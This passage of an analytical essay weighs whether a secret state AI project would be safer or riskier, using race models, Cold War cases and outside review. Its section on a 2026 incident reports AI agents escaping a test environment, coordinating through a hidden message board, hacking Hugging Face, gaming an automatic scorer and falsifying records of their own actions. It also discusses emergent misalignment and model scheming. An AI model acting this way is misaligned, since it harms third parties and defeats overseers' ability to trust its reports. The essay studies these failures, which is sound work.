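When enmity is above about 0.62, every *μ* in this range meets the condition. So in a fully decisive race over a technology that rewards skill, bitter rivals are safer, on average, if they can't see each other's progress.

The first column has the lowest risks, and both papers conclude that the risk is never higher when competitors don't know their own capability than when each privately knows its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this kind of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A state project today can test its own models, so this finding has little practical use for it.

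The comparison changes when luck plays a larger part, meaning that decisiveness, *m*, is lower. If two states have equal capability and know it, each chooses a safety level of *s* = min(1, 2/(*mη*)) in the model. With enmity, *η*, of 0.9, they choose safety of 0.11 at *m* = 20, 0.22 at *m* = 10 and 0.44 at *m* = 5. Below about *m* = 2.2 they take no risks. For evenly matched states, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the cut, so the temptation to cut safety falls in proportion as *m* falls.

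As decisiveness (*m*) falls, states that can't see each other's progress become careful more slowly. A state with a hidden rival will usually be some way ahead or behind, and a moderate fall in *m* barely changes the odds between unequal competitors. Weak states therefore keep taking risks at levels of *m* where rivals who knew they were evenly matched would already be more careful. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with *η* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, public information is riskier above roughly *m* = 6 and private information is riskier below it. At *m* = 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

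Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one or a race is near its end, and low in new fields. In 2023 they warned against hype about imminent success, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that many researchers now expect it within ten years. That makes a late-stage, decisive race easier to imagine. Much recent progress has also come from larger versions of familiar methods, which suggests a high *m*. But the first reasoning models came from a new idea, which another developer might have had first.

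### What the models leave out

Both models give the two states the same kind of information, but when real projects are classified, one state may know much more about its rival than the rival knows about it. The models also fix the information in advance, so states can't spy, bluff or choose what to reveal. And they treat disaster as an accident during the race, leaving out the possibility of war.

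Secrecy might also change values that the models hold constant, such as enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy can obstruct trust and make agreements harder to reach. If it raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, a state with capability 0.9 would reduce its safety from 0.60 to 0.47 under private information. That much damage to relations could cancel the benefit of secrecy between close rivals.

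The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the losing state may train and test dangerous systems during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises as the loser's choices have more effect on whether a disaster happens. Each state then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to let the other be careful.

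*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a related model in which a closer race is not always more dangerous. A highly hostile state that is fairly close behind will deploy a risky technology early, as a gamble for advantage, but if it catches up completely, the shared risk falls. Classification that keeps a bitter rival slightly behind may therefore leave that rival most inclined to gamble.

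### Missiles, satellites and a hidden bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues test their predictions against four historical cases. One is the missile race of the 1950s, which they classify as private information with a wide gap, a combination they predict will be dangerous. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would give up trying to compete. He didn't show the missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

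This case is good evidence that hidden weakness can frighten a rival as much as hidden strength, but it fits the model less well. The Americans built more weapons, which is different from testing a new technology carelessly, and they acted on a false claim, which the model doesn't include. Better information also didn't stop the build-up. The American force grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, after Washington had discovered its mistake.

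The paper's example of public information with a narrow gap is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Each government already knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the US government had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower made speed a priority only after the launch. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958. A close rival's visible success started a race, as the model predicts, although Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less dangerous than most technology races.

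Sputnik and the missile gap are hard to treat as separate tests, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile. Americans could see that the rocket worked but not how few the Soviets had. The success and the secrecy might each have been less alarming alone. An AI project that released one astonishing result and hid everything else could cause similar alarm.

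The paper's example of secrecy calming a close race is South Africa, which worked on nuclear weapons from 1971, completed its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Foreign governments suspected the programme, and the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but no rival began a bomb project in response. The case supports the claim that a hidden project provokes less reaction than an open one. It is weak evidence about close rivals, because the paper presents the two superpowers, which were far ahead, as South Africa's main opponents. South Africa also chose to go slowly to stay hidden, which a state racing for the lead in AI would be reluctant to do.

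The last case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states accept that they are far behind the nuclear powers and receive civilian technology instead of racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues name Argentina and Brazil among the states that could have built weapons but did not want the risk. Those two countries also provide some evidence against the model. They were rivals of similar ability, each with a secret enrichment programme, and their competition eased in the 1980s as they began showing each other their facilities. Both had also returned to civilian rule by then, so openness was not the only cause. But they learned more about each other without racing to the bottom, probably because they were negotiating at the same time.

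### What players do when they fall behind

Formal models assume that competitors calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Pairs of online participants played rival companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points.

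Unsafe choices also added to the risk of a setback that would wipe out the winner's earnings. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 decisions.

The predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if their opponent had done so in the previous round.

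The finding in the paper's title is much weaker. After both players chose Safe in a round, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In the simpler versions, which averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment suggests that falling behind can tempt people into risks, but it doesn't show how strong or general the effect is.

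The experiment also didn't test secrecy, because every player could see the opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk. The imitation effect suggests that hiding a reckless decision might keep a rival from copying it, but hiding a careful one loses the chance to encourage the same care. Governments also have more information, more at stake and more time than people playing a short online game, and an AI disaster could harm the loser of the race as well as the winner.

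### Do rivals race regardless?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to believe that openness would cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI aggressively to seize power. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains that he had expected rivals to speed up when a project announced a milestone, but now thinks they will go about as fast as they can either way.

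Kokotajlo also expects the Chinese government to learn about an American project through spying and hacking, much as Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb. On this view, Beijing would learn little from published reports of a model's capabilities. Publishing a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would not help China build faster either. Secrecy would then mostly keep the American public uninformed. Kokotajlo still wants to keep model weights from terrorists, and he thinks a serious slowdown would require an international agreement. He says he is not confident in the overall argument.

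Some recent work supports his picture of states already racing hard. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up investment, despite acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically, because waiting is dangerous when the other side may move first. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies and find that they too race once the market is large enough, even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. If incentives like these already make everyone race as fast as they can, an announcement can't speed them up much.

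The best reply is that the rivals are not yet racing as hard as they can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers were still moving between countries and leading laboratories, and that many leading models had public weights, which they would not expect in an all-out race. They also argue that no state is certain to race regardless of what others do. A government that sees its opponent racing may conclude that restraint is hopeless, so a state that races because it expects its rival to do so can cause the race it feared. Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of strong models in 2026, which fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view better than Kokotajlo's, although a government could allow that and still run a secret project.

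The information in an announcement can make a rival race harder only if the rival didn't already have it and could still increase its effort. Kokotajlo denies that either condition holds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give good reasons to think the second one held, at least in 2025. The publicity itself might also provoke a rival whose spies had already reported the progress. A secret intelligence report reaches a few officials, whereas a public triumph can embarrass a government in front of its own citizens, as Sputnik embarrassed Eisenhower's.

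The first condition depends on how well states can see each other's progress, and some strategists doubt they see it clearly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe reliably than advocates of deterrence have acknowledged. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will know how far and how fast their competitors have advanced. If these papers are right, rivals learn something new from announcements and could speed up in response, as Kokotajlo once believed. But poor observation also weakens the case for secrecy, because a rival that can't see a project has to guess how advanced it is.

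### Bad guesses and pre-emptive attack

Officials who have to guess about a threat have reason to guess high, because underestimating it could end their careers or their lives, while overestimating it mostly wastes money. The American missile estimates are one example. Another is the fear of a German bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

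In a race for AI, a state that overestimates a rival's progress might attack it. Some strategists propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to giving its owner lasting dominance. Sabotage could escalate from hacking to missile strikes. The threat works only if states can tell when a project is close to lasting dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that when projects are hidden, a government might wrongly conclude that its opponent is training the most advanced system yet in a particular data centre, fire missiles at the building, and risk a nuclear war.

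Research on older weapons suggests that the timetable is the most dangerous thing to leave uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which a strong state watches a weaker one develop a weapon. In the model, the strong state's estimate of how soon the weapon will be ready predicts preventive war better than the fact that the weaker one is arming. A classified AI project might be able to hide its schedule even if it couldn't hide its existence. Its rival would then have reason to be afraid without knowing whether it still had time to negotiate.

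Disclosure isn't always the safer choice, though. If a state is a few months from a system that could disarm its rival, announcing this could provoke the attack that secrecy would have prevented. Hiding progress protects a state when the truth is more alarming than its rival's guess, but needlessly endangers both states when the truth is less alarming. A government can't easily tell which situation it is in unless it knows what its rival believes.

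States may choose secrecy even when it makes war more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), who found that governments prefer to hide their military strength because uncertainty helps them bargain. Secrecy is also hard to abandon later. A state that has spent years exaggerating or concealing its progress will struggle to persuade a frightened rival that its project is smaller than it looks, so it would need to offer evidence the rival could check.

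## How much does a secret AI project lose without outside reviewers?

Classification also limits outside review of a system or its safety case by people who do not answer to the project's leaders, such as academics, staff at other companies or government inspectors. The state can give some of them security clearance, but far fewer people will study a secret system than if the project published its results and sold access.

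### Few judges, and errors that leaders protect

Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project essay opposes training AGI in secret, predicts that a secret project would leave a few dozen people responsible for both aligning the newest models and working out whether they had succeeded. An equally small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. These leaders and officials might have to decide, for example, whether to retrain a model so that people could monitor its reasoning, at great cost and with no certainty that the method would work. Kokotajlo expects the White House to hesitate to call in experts, because each one could leak information.

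Kokotajlo guesses that private companies already typically take three to nine months to announce a new capability after it first appears internally. He expects this delay to grow. In that time, a project whose AI systems did much of the research could build far more powerful systems.

If the project instead published its safety case and let outsiders study its models, he thinks 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into looking for faults. He proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a company still uses internally. These figures are rough guesses, and a researcher who spends an occasional afternoon with a model contributes less than a full-time employee.

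Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had run a research laboratory, thought a secret project could keep an error even after someone inside had spotted it. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), he distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for the sake of prestige, politics or money. Scientists working openly argue over cherished errors in meetings and journals, but in a secret project, he wrote, the dispute almost inevitably becomes a political battle, which the stronger side wins even though everyone uses scientific language. If an AI project's director had promised a minister that a training method was safe and it wasn't, the director would have a cherished error to protect.

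Secrecy strengthens the director's position. Scientists who can't publish depend on their superiors for recognition and promotion. Someone with an unwelcome idea usually has to win support outside the hierarchy before anyone inside will listen, and classification makes that much harder. The leaders of a classified project can also often ignore outside critics, whom they would have to answer in an open project because they would need allies. Kantrowitz thought secrecy would do the most damage in projects that attempt a large advance, because these make many mistakes that nobody can plan for. A project to build AGI would be attempting such an advance.

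He also thought secrecy could work for a short time. An organisation set up in an emergency recruits people who learned their habits in open science, and they may not tolerate colleagues who use secrecy to get ahead. By this reasoning, a two-year crash programme staffed from universities and AI companies would lose less from secrecy than a permanent secret laboratory.

The essay relies mostly on Kantrowitz's own experience and offers few cases. He admitted that researchers, including himself, start with a strong bias towards openness. Private companies develop many successful products in secret, which seems to contradict him, but their customers find the remaining faults after the launch and can take their business elsewhere. A classified project that never releases its model has no customers to do either.

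### A model of missed flaws

Suppose an AI system has one dangerous flaw and *n* people examine it. There is a probability *b* that they all share a blind spot, perhaps because everyone relies on the same test and the flawed system passes it. Otherwise, each reviewer has an independent chance *d* of finding the flaw. The chance that everyone misses it is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)^*n*

The next table uses 0.3 for *b*. The numbers are illustrative, since there are no good estimates of *b* or *d* for a frontier model.

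| Reviewers (*n*) | Missed if *d* = 0.1% | Missed if *d* = 1% | Missed if *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 82% | 33% |
| 300 | 82% | 33% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 33% | 30% | 30% |

With *d* at 1%, a team of 30 misses the flaw 82% of the time and a group of 3,000 misses it about 30% of the time. Most of that improvement comes from the first 300 people. The top of Kokotajlo's range matters only for very obscure flaws. If each reviewer had a 0.01% chance of spotting the flaw, 300 people would miss it 98% of the time and 30,000 would miss it 33% of the time.

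Better access raises *d*, which can make up for having fewer reviewers. Thirty people who can read a model's reasoning and training records, and so each have a 10% chance of finding a flaw, do about as well as 3,000 people who can only type questions into it and each have a 0.1% chance. This is the best argument that a secret project could manage with a small group of cleared reviewers.

Adding reviewers who share the same blind spot can't reduce the risk below *b*, however. If the 30 well-placed insiders hire 30 more people like themselves, their chance of missing the flaw falls only from 33% to 30%. If they bring in the 3,000 outsiders instead, it falls to 11%, provided the outsiders' blind spot is independent of theirs. If both groups have exactly the same blind spot, the outsiders do no better than the extra insiders. The value of outside review therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders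 use different tests and have different ideas about what could go wrong.

Large crowds also raise false alarms. If each of the 3,000 outsiders had a 5% chance of reporting a flaw that didn't exist, the project would have about 150 mistaken reports to check. Its staff might start dismissing reports without reading them properly, which would waste some of the benefit of so many reviewers.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

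In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and others have since published enough to show who noticed what, and when.

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using such a board to move through the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security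 team repaired the affected software and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

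OpenAI's own security monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and the company began to investigate. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents were the attackers, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff. The company announced its responsibility on 21 July.

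The incident gives mixed evidence about how much outside reviewers help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open AI, took it as proof that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI did, but as its victim rather than as a reviewer of OpenAI's models. The victim of a secret project's agents would probably notice them too. Connecting the attack to the project would be harder, since classified staff might need permission to contact the victim and might not be allowed to explain how they had obtained the credentials. However, OpenAI had already begun an internal investigation, which might have found the connection without help. A classified laboratory might also have kept its test machines off any network connected to the internet, which could have prevented the attack.

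The formula treats a flaw as corrected once one person finds it, but leaders may not act on a warning. People at OpenAI saw part of the problem about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, and the tests continued. Suppose leaders fail to act on a correct warning half the time, however many people raise it. With *b* at 0.3 and *d* at 1%, the chance that a flaw remains uncorrected rises from 82% to 91% with 30 reviewers, and from 30% to 65% with 3,000.

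According to OpenAI's account, information about the message board didn't reach the people handling the outage, who treated it as a security problem. This is a more ordinary failure than the one Kantrowitz would expect, in which leaders ignore warnings that embarrass them. Outsiders who saw the agents' messages might have recognised an alignment problem. Clearer rules for passing on warnings might have worked as well, and OpenAI has since adopted some.

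Automatic monitoring might have worked too. OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

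### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI then invited outsiders in. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at its offices. They took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they were able to examine:

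- about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their reasoning;
- some 1.2 million entries from the message board;
- interviews with nine OpenAI researchers.

Wijk and colleagues' most important finding, based on the agents' reasoning, was that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a dishonest answer look legitimate. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a hacking test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the required answers within hours of setting up the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' own actions, although every example the investigators found was a small experiment.

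If the agents had only tried to get the solutions, a developer might have fixed the problem by hiding them better. But agents that falsify records of their work could also mislead the people who use those records to check whether a model is safe. The investigators saw no attempt to deceive humans rather than the scorer, but they couldn't rule out falsified records that were harder to spot.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI would have found alone. Its own inquiry was still under way, and Wijk and colleagues say the company's understanding developed alongside theirs. OpenAI's later report, which drew partly on their work, also describes agents that already had the answers and kept trying to satisfy the scorer.

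The reviewers' access clearly affected what they found. They had planned to spend two days on site and at first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. The company invited them back twice and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They substantially revised their report after each return visit, so in the model's terms, *d* rose while *n* stayed at three.

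OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could examine. It set the dates and had to approve the questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the company's fixes would work. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and did remove some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators couldn't run that model themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has argued that a full investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training and check the planned fixes, which could take weeks or months.

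Outside testers have affected developers' decisions. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said its own staff had seen similar problems, and it trained the model further before release. That year the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

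The CAISI case is encouraging for a secret project because the testers were government employees, whom the state could give security clearances. The Apollo case is weaker evidence for outside review, since Anthropic might have made the same changes without Apollo's advice. In both cases, the developers invited the testers and later described the results themselves, so there may be unreported reviews that found nothing or that a company ignored.

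Disclosure also lets other developers learn from a flaw. Axios notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests. If a secret project had an accident like OpenAI's and told nobody, other developers could keep using similar training methods without knowing the danger.

### A flaw that outsiders found

The clearest example of outside researchers discovering a new kind of flaw is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues called it a "surprising finding" in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The institutions listed in a later *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), include universities, safety research groups and Britain's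 AISI, but no company that builds frontier models.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes without warning them. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. But when the researchers asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended violence, praised Nazi ideology or wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none.

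In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers inferred that the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

A company that checked only whether the additional training had changed the model's programming would have missed this. OpenAI had better access to GPT-4o than the researchers did and could have found the flaw first. It may have done so without publishing the result, so the case doesn't prove that insiders missed the flaw. It does show that outsiders with limited access to a commercial model can find a serious problem that its developer hasn't announced.

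Publication let others test and extend the result. Other researchers produced similar behaviour by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, and in some cases up to 40% of answers were misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that the problem can arise from reward hacking in the kind of training developers use for their products. That study depended on access that outsiders rarely have.

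Critics have questioned whether harmful examples are necessary to produce emergent misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports training models on harmless material, including a set of unusual aesthetic preferences, and then asking them the same sort of questions. About 5.9% of the coherent answers were misaligned after the aesthetic training, and 4.5% after training on a taste for toilet humour and similar subjects. Another team had reported 4% after training on deliberately flawed code. These rates are well below the 20% in GPT-4o, so they don't account for that result, but they suggest some of the smaller effects may come from almost any unusual training. A secret project that had discovered emergent misalignment would have had fewer people to challenge its explanation.

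Later work also shows how reviewers can all miss the same problem. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on common remedies, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data or giving the model harmless training afterwards. Models given these remedies passed general tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled their original training. Reviewers who all used the general tests would have missed this, however many of them there were. Someone who knew what was in the training data would have had a much better idea of what to ask.

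### Weaker models and deeper access

Most outside researchers work with public or commercial models, which may be weaker than a secret project's best system, and some flaws appear only in more capable models. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker recent models but occurred in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers with only the weaker models might have concluded that there was no problem.

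The same figures show that outsiders don't always need the best model to find a problem. They found the effect in GPT-4o and then saw it grow in its successor. They also reproduced it, at a lower rate, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A secret project can therefore learn about flaws in its own model from outside research on public ones, as long as those are only months behind. But the more successfully the project keeps its lead, the less anyone can learn about its system from public models. Kantrowitz wanted governments to fund similar open research on military technology, kept separate from classified programmes so that it would not reveal their decisions.

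Insiders also have records that outsiders can't get by studying a public model. When OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack, it found that the model had tried to probe hidden files and network settings more often as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this cheating. Someone testing only the finished model could have seen it cheat but would have struggled to learn why.

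A few outsiders with such records, like the three investigators at OpenAI, may therefore be more useful than thousands without them. But a project that relies on a few reviewers has to choose them well, and its leaders will be tempted to choose people who already agree with them. Those reviewers would have a high *d* for the problems they expected but might miss the same other problems that the project misses.

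### Could AI systems replace outside reviewers?

A secret project could try to make up for its small staff by having AI systems search for flaws. Anthropic has already experimented with using AI agents as alignment researchers. A government with enough computers could give thousands of copies of such an agent full access to its records and run them all at once inside a secure building. This would raise both *n* and *d* without requiring new security clearances.

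The METR and Redwood investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done the work in the available time without this help. But the agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and the agents' reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher, given enough time, would have avoided most of these errors.

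GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. When it reviewed transcripts, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was supposed to be examining. The investigators never saw it lie to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

*b* represents this risk. Ten thousand copies of one model are much less useful than ten thousand people with different training, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. If a flaw in the model leads it to overlook or hide the same flaw in another system, all the copies may do so. If there is a 60% chance that they all do, the project will miss the flaw at least 60% of the time, however many copies it runs.

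Using another developer's model might help. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so none of the data left the company, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days it would have expected. A classified project could examine its system the same way, running several open-weight models from different developers on its own network. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and some learn from one another's outputs, so they probably still miss some of the same problems.

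## What do earlier secret programmes show?

No government has published the record of a secret frontier AI project, so evidence about how well secret projects catch their own mistakes has to come from older technologies. Bomb design, nuclear reactors and cryptography each offer two secret or partly secret programmes that turned out differently. Comparing programmes within one field keeps the technology roughly constant, though not the country, the decade or the people in charge.

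### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, who led the project's research in Chicago, thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

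For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it. Most of the loss comes from radiation given off by hot electrons, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the rates of energy gain and loss across a wide range of temperatures.

Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that every collision close enough for two nuclei to touch would cause a reaction, and that all the energy released would stay in the air and heat it. Even under these assumptions, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The losses were always at least about 1.6 times the gains, and the ratio was that low only at temperatures that no bomb under consideration could produce.

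The surviving account of this work, written in 1946, the year after the first nuclear test, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. It called for more research because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. A few people working in secret had answered their project's most important safety question correctly because they understood the main source of energy loss and could use a worst-case number for what they didn't know.

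### Castle Bravo

By contrast, the designers of a later bomb made a wrong assumption about its fuel. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers expected a yield of five or six megatons and got 15. The fuel was lithium deuteride, and about 40% of its lithium was the lighter form, lithium-6. When a lithium-6 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, which fuses readily. The designers thought the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the fusion broke lithium-7 apart into helium, tritium and another neutron, which greatly increased the yield.

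The physicists who studied the atmosphere had assumed the worst about a reaction they couldn't measure, while the bomb's designers treated one as negligible. A crude worst-case estimate would have counted all the lithium as lithium-6. Scaling the predicted six megatons from 40% lithium-6 to 100% gives 15 megatons, the same as the actual yield. The exact match is partly luck, since much of the yield came from uranium rather than fusion, but with that estimate the people planning the test would have known to prepare for a much larger explosion.

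Openness would have improved the odds of catching the mistake, though nobody can say by how much. Breaking up lithium-7 takes about 2.5 million electronvolts, and the neutrons in a hydrogen bomb can carry 14 million, so anyone with published values for the masses of the nuclei could have worked out that the reaction was possible. A well-equipped university laboratory could probably have measured how often it happened by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7 and counting the tritium. But the choice of fuel was secret, so outsiders had little reason to treat the measurement as urgent. Los Alamos had a reason and still missed the reaction. Openness might also have done little harm, because the Soviet Union had already exploded a device containing lithium deuteride in August 1953.

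The unexpected yield explains only part of the harm. Fallout reached inhabited islands, and the people of Rongelap waited about two days for evacuation. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, had recommended having the means to evacuate people, but the military refused on the grounds that there would be no fallout, according to the National Security Archive's *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test* (2024). Merril Eisenbud, who directed an AEC health and safety laboratory, later recalled that an influential group of soldiers and civilians had insisted that the previous big hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, had produced no fallout.

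This resembles what Kantrowitz called a cherished error, because influential people held on to a convenient belief against the advice of the safety staff. Outside scientists could have challenged that belief if they had seen the 1952 fallout measurements. After the accident, they learned a good deal about the bomb without permission. Japanese researchers analysed ash from the fishing boat, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat used their results to work out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium, which was one of its main design secrets.

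### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has kept the designs of its submarine reactors secret since the 1950s. By its own count, its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the programme and ran it until 1982, relied on strict internal accountability:

- He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, which made it hard for fleet commanders to overrule him on safety.
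- His representatives at shipyards and contractors reported directly to him, and captains wrote to him personally about problems.
- He interviewed the officers who would run the reactors. They studied the physics and practised on reactors on land before they went to sea.
- A separate board examined crews once their ships were in service.

Secrecy kept the public out of the programme, but cleared reviewers from outside the Navy also checked the work of Rickover's engineers. A civilian committee of reactor experts, which advised the AEC on the safety of power stations, examined naval designs too. Rickover was a weak point because he was responsible for both building the reactors and keeping them safe, and few people inside the programme could have stopped him if he had been wrong.

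Outsiders also can't fully check the Navy's record. In April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst, and that the reactor then shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. Rickover later changed the procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. The Navy classed the loss as a flooding accident, although the reactor shutdown may have contributed. The Navy withheld most of the inquiry's records until a lawsuit forced it to start releasing them in 2020.

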